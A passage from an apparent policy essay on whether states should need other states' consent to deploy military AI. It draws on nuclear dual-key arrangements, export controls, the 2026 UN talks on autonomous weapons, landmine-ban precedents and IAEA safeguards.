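Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. It left punishment to each country's own law and kept the veto. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

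Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, when the Americans had to give up very little. The United States could have taken this information and then withdrawn, which the paper compares to a hidden American veto. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. In August 1945 he had also begun a crash programme to build his own bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb.

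An authority that licensed military AI would face the same dispute over who discloses what first, and some conditions are worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies are developing AI and that outsiders can verify nuclear activities more easily. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

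### Two keys

Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated sixty American-made Thor missiles in eastern England. Britain owned the missiles and the United States owned the nuclear warheads. A British officer had a key that launched the missile, and an American officer had another that armed the warhead, so a nuclear attack with a Thor required the consent of both countries.

The keys enforced a political agreement between the U.S. and UK governments. In their *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), known as the Murphy–Dean agreement after its negotiators, they agreed that their leaders would speak personally and decide together, with "the minimum delay". According to *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the agreement, later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed it.

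The agreement also covered American bombers based in Britain, but the British had no key for these, only a promise of a joint decision. The United States kept the right to move its aircraft to bases elsewhere. A prime minister who doubted the promise could do little about it in the middle of a crisis.

Two allies could similarly lock a drone's autonomous mode until an officer from each country entered a code. The lock would be much weaker than Thor's, because a drone's owner may be able to replace the software that checks the codes, whereas Britain could not simply make another American warhead. Shared control also depends on a good deal of trust, and it is hard to imagine the United States giving the Soviet Union a key as it did Britain.

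### The supplier's right to refuse

American law requires an agreement before the United States exports reactors or significant amounts of nuclear fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2024) explains that a partner without nuclear weapons must normally promise not to use the exports for any military purpose, and to get American consent before it passes the material to a third country, enriches it, or reprocesses it (extracts plutonium from used fuel). The partner must normally also agree that the United States can demand all the exports back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or abandons international inspection.

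These rights cover only the supplier's own goods and what the buyer makes with them. A partner can still enrich uranium bought elsewhere, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*. The United Arab Emirates closed this gap in 2009 by giving up enrichment and reprocessing, but few others have done the same. Saudi Arabia reportedly resisted a similar promise for years. It signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026). The deal is expected to come into force in December despite criticism from nonproliferation experts, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

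A government that exports military AI could attach similar conditions, for example that the buyer's drones may not attack people autonomously without the exporter's permission. It would have more power than a company in Anthropic's position, since it controls export licences and can cut off spare parts and updates. The United States already requires foreign buyers to use its weapons only for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, but most governments also describe repression as "internal security". Export conditions also don't restrain the suppliers themselves, which for advanced AI are mainly the United States and China.

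### Four claims behind the proposal

Anyone who wants a consent requirement has to defend four claims:

1. No state should be the only judge of its own case.
2. Other states would block abusive uses more often than sound ones.
3. The delay is tolerable.
4. The other states can enforce the requirement.

The first is an old principle of justice, and weapons reviews breach it. Heyns described them as "internal introspection, not external inspection". A rival government that votes on a drone's use is not impartial either, because it gains whenever the drone is grounded. The principle supports an independent judge, such as a court or a panel of inspectors, but giving the decision to other governments requires a further argument.

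That argument is probably strongest against aggression, because neighbouring states are the likely victims, know the region, and have good reason to examine a new weapon closely. Foreign governments often have little to gain from objecting to repression, however, and some would like to keep that option for themselves.

Governments also refuse consent for reasons unrelated to abuse, and this can block defensive uses. In 2022 Switzerland applied its neutrality law and refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, which needed it for anti-aircraft guns to defend itself against Russian attacks.

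### How often a vote would get it right

A consent requirement can fail by blocking a sound deployment or by letting an abusive one through. Suppose that five outside states must all agree, and that each decides independently, objecting to a sound deployment with probability 0.05 and to an abusive one with probability 0.6. The sound deployment then passes with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the abusive one with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

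Whether those figures are good depends on how common abuse is. If ten of every hundred proposals are abusive, the five states will block nearly all ten, but also about twenty of the ninety sound ones, so two thirds of their refusals would be mistakes. If blocking a proposal took two objections instead of one, they would stop about nine of the abusive proposals and only two of the sound ones. The two-objection rule seems better unless the abuse in question is catastrophic.

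Unanimity gets harder to reach as the group grows. If each of 128 states, roughly the number of parties to the CCW, independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a sound proposal, it would pass only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸).

Real governments do not decide independently. Suppose three of the five are allies that always vote the same way, and that together they are as likely to object as a single state was before.

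| Votes needed to approve | Sound use passes, all independent | Abusive use blocked, all independent | Sound use passes, three allies | Abusive use blocked, three allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 77% | 99% | 86% | 94% |
| At least four | 98% | 91% | 95% | 74% |
| At least three | 99.9% | 68% | 95% | 60% |

When all five states must agree, the alliance makes approval easier because there are only three separate opinions. A large group benefits more from such alliances. If the 128 states voted as twenty blocs, each with a 1% chance of objecting, a sound proposal would pass about 82% of the time. But when four of the five votes are enough, the alliance makes the five states much worse at catching abuse, and when three are enough, the allies alone decide every outcome.

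Designers of a consent rule should worry more about which states vote than about how many do. If three of the five voting states are friends of the deploying state and never object, the other two still block 84% of abusive uses under unanimity, but none under a rule that needs only three votes. If one of the five is an enemy that objects to everything, unanimity blocks every use.

The probabilities are invented, and 0.6 is surely too high for some abuses. If each state had only a 10% chance of objecting to a system meant for repression, five states deciding independently would block it 41% of the time, even if all five had to consent.

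Abusive governments among the voters make this worse, since they may approve each other's systems in the expectation of a favour in return. Excluding them would require states to agree on which governments are abusive, and the excluded governments would have no reason to obey the rule. If approval must be unanimous, however, one honest objector is enough to block a system. An abusive government can also be a useful voter, because a dictator who fears invasion will examine a neighbour's drones closely.

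### Self-defence and decisions in seconds

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves against armed attack until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state under attack does not need anyone's permission to fight back, although it must report its actions to the Council. A consent requirement could therefore leave a victim waiting for the votes of states that are under no threat or are friendly to the attacker.

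But the right to self-defence has never included a right to use every weapon. States have renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and they may not use them even when they are losing a defensive war. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a weapon that is already unlawful does not become lawful because a state uses it in self-defence. It could not decide, however, whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, which suggests that courts are reluctant to insist on this limit in the hardest cases.

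This reply works well for a rule that states have accepted in advance and that covers a defined type of weapon. It is weaker when a state must ask for consent again in the middle of a war. Many arms treaties let a member withdraw after a few months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a consent treaty would almost certainly need such a clause. An attacked state could hardly wait months, so it might also need a right to deploy at once and justify doing so afterwards. An aggressor would claim the same right by calling its attack self-defence.

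Consent may also take too long to obtain. A warship may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and no committee can meet in that time. Even a human supervisor may be too slow. Heyns warned that the power to override a robot may mean little when the robot makes decisions in nanoseconds. Instead of voting on each shot, states could give standing consent in peacetime to systems that only intercept missiles and fire only at objects, much as the US directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

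Cold War planners also saved time by letting forces prepare before the decision to attack. Under the American procedures in the Murphy–Dean agreement, bombers could take off and fly towards their targets as soon as radar or other sources showed that an attack was under way, but they could not cross a specified line without further orders. An army could similarly load an autonomous mode onto its drones and train its crews while it waited for consent to switch the mode on. This arrangement is only as secure as the lock on that mode, because a state that has finished preparing can cheat very quickly.

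States could require consent for each software update, a middle option between requiring it for every shot and requiring it only for new weapons. When the United States consents to the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, the executive branch must normally publish notice at least fifteen days before the consent takes effect, and a new nuclear agreement must be before Congress for ninety days. Buyers can accept these delays because reprocessing used fuel isn't urgent. But drone makers in Ukraine have had to change their software within weeks as the Russians changed their jamming, so a ninety-day wait for each update would have left them permanently behind.

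### Enforcement and the states outside

Unlike Thor's keys, which worked without a court or an inspector, a supplier's rights depend on somebody being willing to use them. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India described the test as a peaceful explosion. Congress responded in 1978 with much stricter conditions on nuclear exports, but in 2006 it exempted cooperation with India from some of them. A later agreement between the two countries gave India consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, provided it did so in a new plant under international inspection.

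Kerr and Nikitin explain that the president can also waive the cut-off of exports to a country that breaks the rules if he finds that it would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or security. Governments have good reasons to want that flexibility, but it also means that a buyer who matters enough to the supplier can expect a waiver.

A consent treaty for military AI would have no equivalent of the dual-key system used for Thor missiles, and in most cases no supplier could cut off a state that violated it. Before other states could respond, they would have to notice that a government had deployed a system without their consent, which would be hard if it had only updated its software.

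States that never joined would face no restriction. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that policymakers may resist regulating alone for fear of losing a strategic advantage. The usual remedy is a treaty that takes effect only when key states have ratified it. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 names 44 such states, and it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified it. A small group of allies could start without their rivals, but their agreement would restrict only one another's militaries, which are the ones they fear least.

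### Approving a class of system or each use

Governments could consent once to a whole class of systems, such as ship defences against missiles, or separately to each use. The United States and Japan have tried both approaches with nuclear fuel. From 1978, Japan needed American approval for each transfer of used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. In 1988, the two governments replaced these requests with advance consent for thirty years. This let Japan's power companies plan ahead, but the United States gave up regular opportunities to reconsider.

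Only requiring other states to approve each use of military AI could stop a lawful drone from being used in an unlawful war. But a government that asked permission for an attack would reveal the target, the timing and something about what the drone can do to any rivals among the states voting. This would harm an honest government defending itself as much as an aggressor. Approval of each use therefore makes sense mainly where neither surprise nor speed matters, such as when one country wants to transfer its drones to another.

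Other states can approve a class of systems in peacetime, and the state seeking approval need not reveal any plans. Whether this works depends on how the class is defined. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that meets two tests: it cannot work without machine learning that brings risks such as misidentified targets, and that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. Their definition would include Lavender, even if a human approved every strike, and exclude software that predicts when a truck needs a new gearbox. It also avoids the label "fully autonomous", which helps because some drones can switch between human and machine control during a mission.

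A class approval doesn't specify who will be attacked, and it can go out of date as the software changes. Conditions could reduce these problems. For example, the approval might cover attacks on vehicles but not on people, expire after two years, and lapse early if the owner adds a new way of choosing targets. States would have to agree on those conditions and on the definition before they could vote on any drone. A single state's objection can block agreement in the CCW, where states have mostly discussed autonomous weapons.

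## How the consensus rule has worked in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980, and its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The main treaty doesn't restrict any weapon; the limits are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention has no inspectors.

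The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus, so a decision fails if any of them formally objects. The chair circulates a text, hears complaints, revises it and eventually asks whether anyone still objects. A state that dislikes the text can record its reservations and still let it pass.

The consensus rule comes more from procedure and habit than from the convention itself. Article 8 lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested in September 2026 that states explore that route. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so a majority could probably start negotiations but not adopt a protocol on its own.

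The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). That is fair if one excludes a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Why the major powers prefer this forum

Military powers favor the CCW. Russia called it "the best possible platform" for discussing autonomous weapons and said any other forum would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. At the same meeting, India warned against parallel sets of rules, and the United States wanted to keep the discussion in a framework that "has just shown that it can deliver".

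These governments have an interest in keeping the talks in the CCW, where each of them has a veto. Its focus on the laws of war also keeps the talks away from what a government does to its own citizens. But some supporters of a treaty want to stay in the CCW too. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate and, in the same speech, cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because it wants states with different security interests and technical abilities to take part.

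A state may have reason to block a protocol it could simply decline to join, because the protocol can still cause it trouble. Allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations that use the weapon, and courts may eventually treat a widely accepted rule as customary law, which can bind states that never signed the protocol. Turkey had this in mind in September, when it stated that its acceptance of the expert group's text did not acknowledge any settled rule of customary law.

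### From informal meetings to a draft

CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in November 2013, a few months after Heyns's report. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to any party and also works by consensus.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which added no new legal prohibitions. The principles affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review whether new weapons are lawful. They also describe the CCW as an appropriate place to discuss the subject.

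Progress then slowed. Many states wanted a negotiating mandate from the December 2021 review conference but did not get one. In March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to approve the group's agenda, so delegates had to spend the session in informal talks.

The parties agreed on a more specific task in 2023, asking the group to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, so states that wanted a treaty could treat the work as a first draft, while their opponents could treat it as a discussion paper.

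The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text in 2024 and revised it for two and a half years. The December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This condition is normal in diplomacy and lets delegations trade one paragraph for another. It also means a state can go along with a text for years and reopen it in the final week.

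### The final week in September 2026

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair explains why he deleted a paragraph that had been through numerous versions. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the weaker "should" might have diluted obligations that states already had. He saw no wording that would satisfy everybody, so he took the paragraph out and left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

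The text was still unfinished the next day, the group's last. The chair proposed to "stop the clock", the diplomatic practice of treating a meeting as if it had not yet reached its deadline, and the group adopted its report that evening. Austria later called the outcome "quite below our expectations" and said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

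### What the experts agreed on

The report's main achievement is a shared description of the weapon, which *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes in full. In short, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

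According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained before the adoption that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation selected by soldiers and a class of targets from which the system itself chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class falls under the description. The Pentagon's directive contains a similar distinction.

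Sari thinks the wording may cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network where any of several sensors might pass a target to any of several weapons, equipment that is not itself a weapon could count as part of one and so need a legal review. Software such as Lavender would still fall outside the description.

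**Human control.** The report requires human judgement and control so that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and it describes how people exercise them. Italy noted that people may do this directly or indirectly, which presumably covers a commander who sets the limits of an attack beforehand. Turkey recorded its understanding that the report creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Panama complained that the report lacked guidance on applying human judgement in practice.

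Even so, the United States shifted its position on the wording somewhat. In 2025 it objected to combining judgement and control in a single package because it thought a merged standard would invite different interpretations, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. In September 2026 the American delegate praised the paragraphs on both concepts as critical advances.

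States are to conduct legal reviews of weapons themselves. Turkey interprets this to mean that each state must do so only as far as its own obligations require, and it has not joined the protocol whose Article 36 requires such reviews. The group did not settle when a state must repeat the review after modifying a weapon, and France and the United States both listed this question as unresolved. It is therefore still unclear, for example, whether a remotely piloted drone needs a new review when a software update makes it autonomous.

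The report calls for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. France said the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations still needed work. During drafting, one delegation wanted tests to reproduce the unpredictability of real combat.

Delegates discussed record keeping mostly as "traceability", the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system came to act as it did. In January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants wanted language on traceability restored. Others defended it during later drafting. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions responsibility and accountability but no separate duty to keep logs.

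Under the December 2025 draft, states would exchange practices voluntarily. After the report was adopted, the United States and India each asked for such exchanges under the next mandate. The American delegate described them as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that reduces suspicion without limiting arms.

The chair's summary includes neither verification nor outside audits. In the interpreted transcript, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the report's contents, but he most likely meant the checks that states carry out on their own weapons. Turkey also stated for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, both of which an auditor would want to see.

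The elements are not binding. The group asked the review conference to endorse them and to decide, again by consensus, what the group should do next.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The conference was due to finish on Friday 20 November, but delegates talked through the night, and the push failed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

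They settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. According to the legal news service Jurist, the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But any party can still object to a paragraph, the recommendation on legal form or the adoption of the final text.

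Russia resisted most. In September it said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that states should choose their own methods of human control and that the group should remain a forum for discussion. In November it raised procedural objections from the first day. The Guardian called its conduct "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics", and diplomats at the talks accused it of filibustering.

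The same diplomats said that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for a text that everyone could accept. But the United States wanted voluntary norms rather than a treaty. In September it had suggested that the work would need several years, more sessions and specialist subgroups. In November it proposed allowing five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that proposal and said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

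Accounts of the European powers' positions are harder to reconcile. The Guardian listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also reported that European and NATO states had expressed support for or openness to a new protocol. France's position in September suggests how both could be true. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work with any mandate that attracted consensus. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not mention a treaty. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration as early as 2017. All three are probably willing to negotiate a text if they do not have to promise in advance that it will be binding.

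Campaigners have long counted Peru among the states that favour a ban. Its ambassador had a more neutral role as chair of the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, and in September he called the experts' report a solid foundation for further work.

China was more open to new rules than Russia or the United States. It told the September meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and wanted a mutually acceptable mandate, and the Guardian counted it among the states willing to have a new protocol. But in a 2022 paper, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and defined the unacceptable kind narrowly, by five features. These included that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started and that it learned and extended its own abilities while operating. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could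 sign a ban on those terms and keep nearly everything it is building.

The conference also argued over who could attend. States outside the convention normally attend as observers, without a veto. Egypt, which signed the convention in 1981 but never ratified it, had submitted a working paper to the expert group. On the last day, the exclusion of several non-members from the negotiations led to a rare protest, and Egyptian delegates shouted at the chair. Their complaint points to a limit of the consensus rule, which protects the 128 parties but gives more than sixty other states no say.

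Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### What the numbers count

Supporters of a treaty often cite large majorities, but the figures measure different things.

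| Figure | What it counts | Which states it covers | What a state had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | Votes for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, October 2026 | All 193 UN members | Vote for a text with no binding force |
| 98 | States that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, November 2026 | States inside and outside the CCW | State a position |
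| Over 70 | States ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, September 2026 | 66 are CCW parties | State a position |
| 1 | Objections needed to block a decision | The 128 CCW parties | Object |

The General Assembly figure is the largest because a yes vote commits a government to very little. The Assembly decides by majority, and its earlier resolutions on the subject asked for steps such as a report on states' views and the New York consultations of May 2025. A government can support more discussion while opposing a treaty. At least 65 of the 163 states were not on the list of 98. The most important powers are often missing from these majorities. When the committee first voted on such a resolution, in November 2023, Russia and India voted against it and China abstained.

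The count of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a little stronger than Jurist's description of the same tally. Jurist says the tally includes states that are merely open to negotiation, which doesn't commit them to any particular rule.

In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that 66 parties to the CCW were ready to negotiate, which may be the most relevant figure for this forum. That is just over half of the membership and enough for a majority under Article 8, but a single objection can still block them under the consensus rule.

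### What happened with landmines and cluster munitions

Defenders of consensus argue that rules on autonomous weapons are worth little unless the states that build most of these weapons take part, and that only a veto will keep those states in the talks. Critics reply that the rule lets the states most in need of restraint block any limits on themselves. Governments have twice had to decide whether to keep to consensus in talks on other weapons.

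In May 1996 CCW parties agreed on a revised protocol that restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them. That October, Canada invited like-minded governments to write a complete ban outside the convention. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, fourteen months after the invitation. In November 2006 CCW parties failed to agree on a negotiating mandate that would satisfy critics of cluster munitions. Norway convened separate talks the following February, and states adopted a ban in Dublin 15 months later, in May 2008. Docherty's 15 months is therefore realistic for a group that agrees on its aim and can proceed without objectors.

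The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. Still, parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half in the ban's first fifteen years. The ban also influenced some countries that did not join. In 2014 the United States said it would use anti-personnel mines only on the Korean Peninsula. Later administrations dropped and restored that limit, however, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Britain, France and Germany joined both treaties, so their hesitation in November 2026 might not last if a similar process began for autonomous weapons.

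This history also gives some support to the case for consensus. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the landmine ban, but all accepted the revised CCW protocol, which requires mines to be detectable and many of them to deactivate themselves. The protocol's rules are modest and less strict than the ban, but the two treaties together restrained more states than either would have alone.

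The CCW failed to agree on a protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. The United States and other large producers supported a draft that would have banned some older types. About fifty states, many of them parties to the stricter Convention on Cluster Munitions, opposed it because they thought it would legitimise weapons that the convention had banned. Supporters of a strong rule, as well as great powers, can therefore use the veto. If they block a weaker rule, the armies with the largest stocks may have no rule at all.

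Countries may leave a weapons ban when a likely enemy has not joined it, as happened recently with the mine ban treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Most parties to both treaties have stayed, but those that left were among the most likely to need the weapons.

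The same pressure would probably be stronger for autonomous weapons, because armed forces are now reorganising around drones, whereas by 1997 many generals thought anti-personnel mines had limited value. A treaty among the 98 states might settle a definition and influence buyers and middle powers, but governments that expect to fight Russia would be reluctant to accept strict limits that Russia had refused.

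In thirteen years, consensus has not produced a binding limit on autonomous weapons, and on that point the record supports the critics more than the defenders. The defenders can fairly cite the September report, in which Russia, the United States, China and India accepted the same description of the weapon. But the report obliges them to do nothing, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a rule. The most promising use of the next two years may be to draft rules inside the CCW with a credible plan to leave. Canada had such a plan for landmines and Norway had one for cluster munitions, so the states that wanted weaker rules could no longer win by waiting.

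A treaty negotiated outside the UN talks would not automatically provide for inspections. Parties to the landmine and cluster munition bans report on their own stocks each year, and other parties can ask them for clarification. This has worked fairly well for weapons that a government can count and then destroy in front of witnesses.

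## What nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties check

A government can blow up its landmines in front of witnesses, but the witnesses cannot tell whether it has hidden others. No inspectors could rule that out completely, so negotiators have had to decide how much certainty is enough. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, gave the best-known answer in 1988, when the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Nitze said that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. His words appear in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report on a later treaty, New START.

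Nitze's standard tolerates small violations and depends on how strong the side doing the checking is. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the senators that extra Russian warheads would make little difference, because American submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate. The United States could therefore manage with fairly few inspections, while a weaker country might need many more. The committee added that verification works best when the risk of getting caught deters a government from cheating, which Nitze had left out.

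### Watching from outside and inspecting by consent

A state can photograph another country's missile bases from space and track its test flights by radar without its permission. Treaties call these methods "national technical means." The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on them entirely. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal missiles from it.

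Inspection requires consent. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that data exchanges, notifications and inspections supplement a state's own monitoring. They come with a right to demand an explanation of a suspected violation, and the other side must respond.

But a government can withdraw its consent. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, after which both sides stopped exchanging data. The United States kept monitoring Russia's arsenal and concluded in its 2024 compliance report that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for part of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) points out that American officials reached this conclusion without on-site inspections.

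Such monitoring works best on large objects that spend time outdoors, and it works only for countries with good satellites and intelligence services. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a formal verification regime may be necessary for weapons that a state can develop in secret, such as chemical and nuclear weapons.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

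The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs the best-known inspection system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards, which are its measures for detecting the diversion of nuclear material. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

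Safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that obtaining enough of the right material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both metals are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, along with the design of each plant. Each plant's operators then keep accounts of the material. They take the opening stock, add what has arrived or been produced, subtract what has left, and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end of the period. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error, so the agency tests whether the difference is too large for error to explain.

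Detecting diversion is harder at large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary says that inspectors are unlikely to detect a diversion hidden within a large measurement error. It also lists tricks such as using dummy fuel rods and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

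Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor materials between visits. Once they have measured a container's contents, they can close it with a seal that shows any tampering, and some seals electronically record each opening. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since a worker may have damaged it by accident, but inspectors then know which container to remeasure.

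The agency also has figures for how much missing material matters and how soon it should detect the loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadlines below come from the glossary's 2001 edition, in which the IAEA allowed more time for states where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

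| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb components | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

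These figures quantify Nitze's standard but don't fully meet it. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish components about three weeks before the deadline. For the most dangerous material, the system therefore depends on cameras, seals and the state's fear of discovery.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounting cannot find material that a state never declared. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

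The agency began designing stronger measures in 1993, and in 1997 its board adopted the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must also report on its nuclear research, its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its manufacture of specialised equipment. Inspectors gain access to more places, including some with no declared nuclear material. They can wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, where analysts can identify particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and work out what people have been doing in the building.

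Baker finds that this stronger system has had no known major failures, whereas its predecessor repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. The stronger system may still have missed violations that remain secret. Inspectors also rely on tips from outsiders. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the agency inspected and found Iran in violation of its obligations.

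Even with the protocol, safeguards mostly keep civilian material out of weapons and do not monitor armed forces. A member may withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine reactors, after making an arrangement with the agency. For the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the agency's 2024 conclusions covered only material in selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Inspectors of military AI would have to examine what these safeguards do not cover, including the armed forces of the great powers.

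### How many items inspectors need to check

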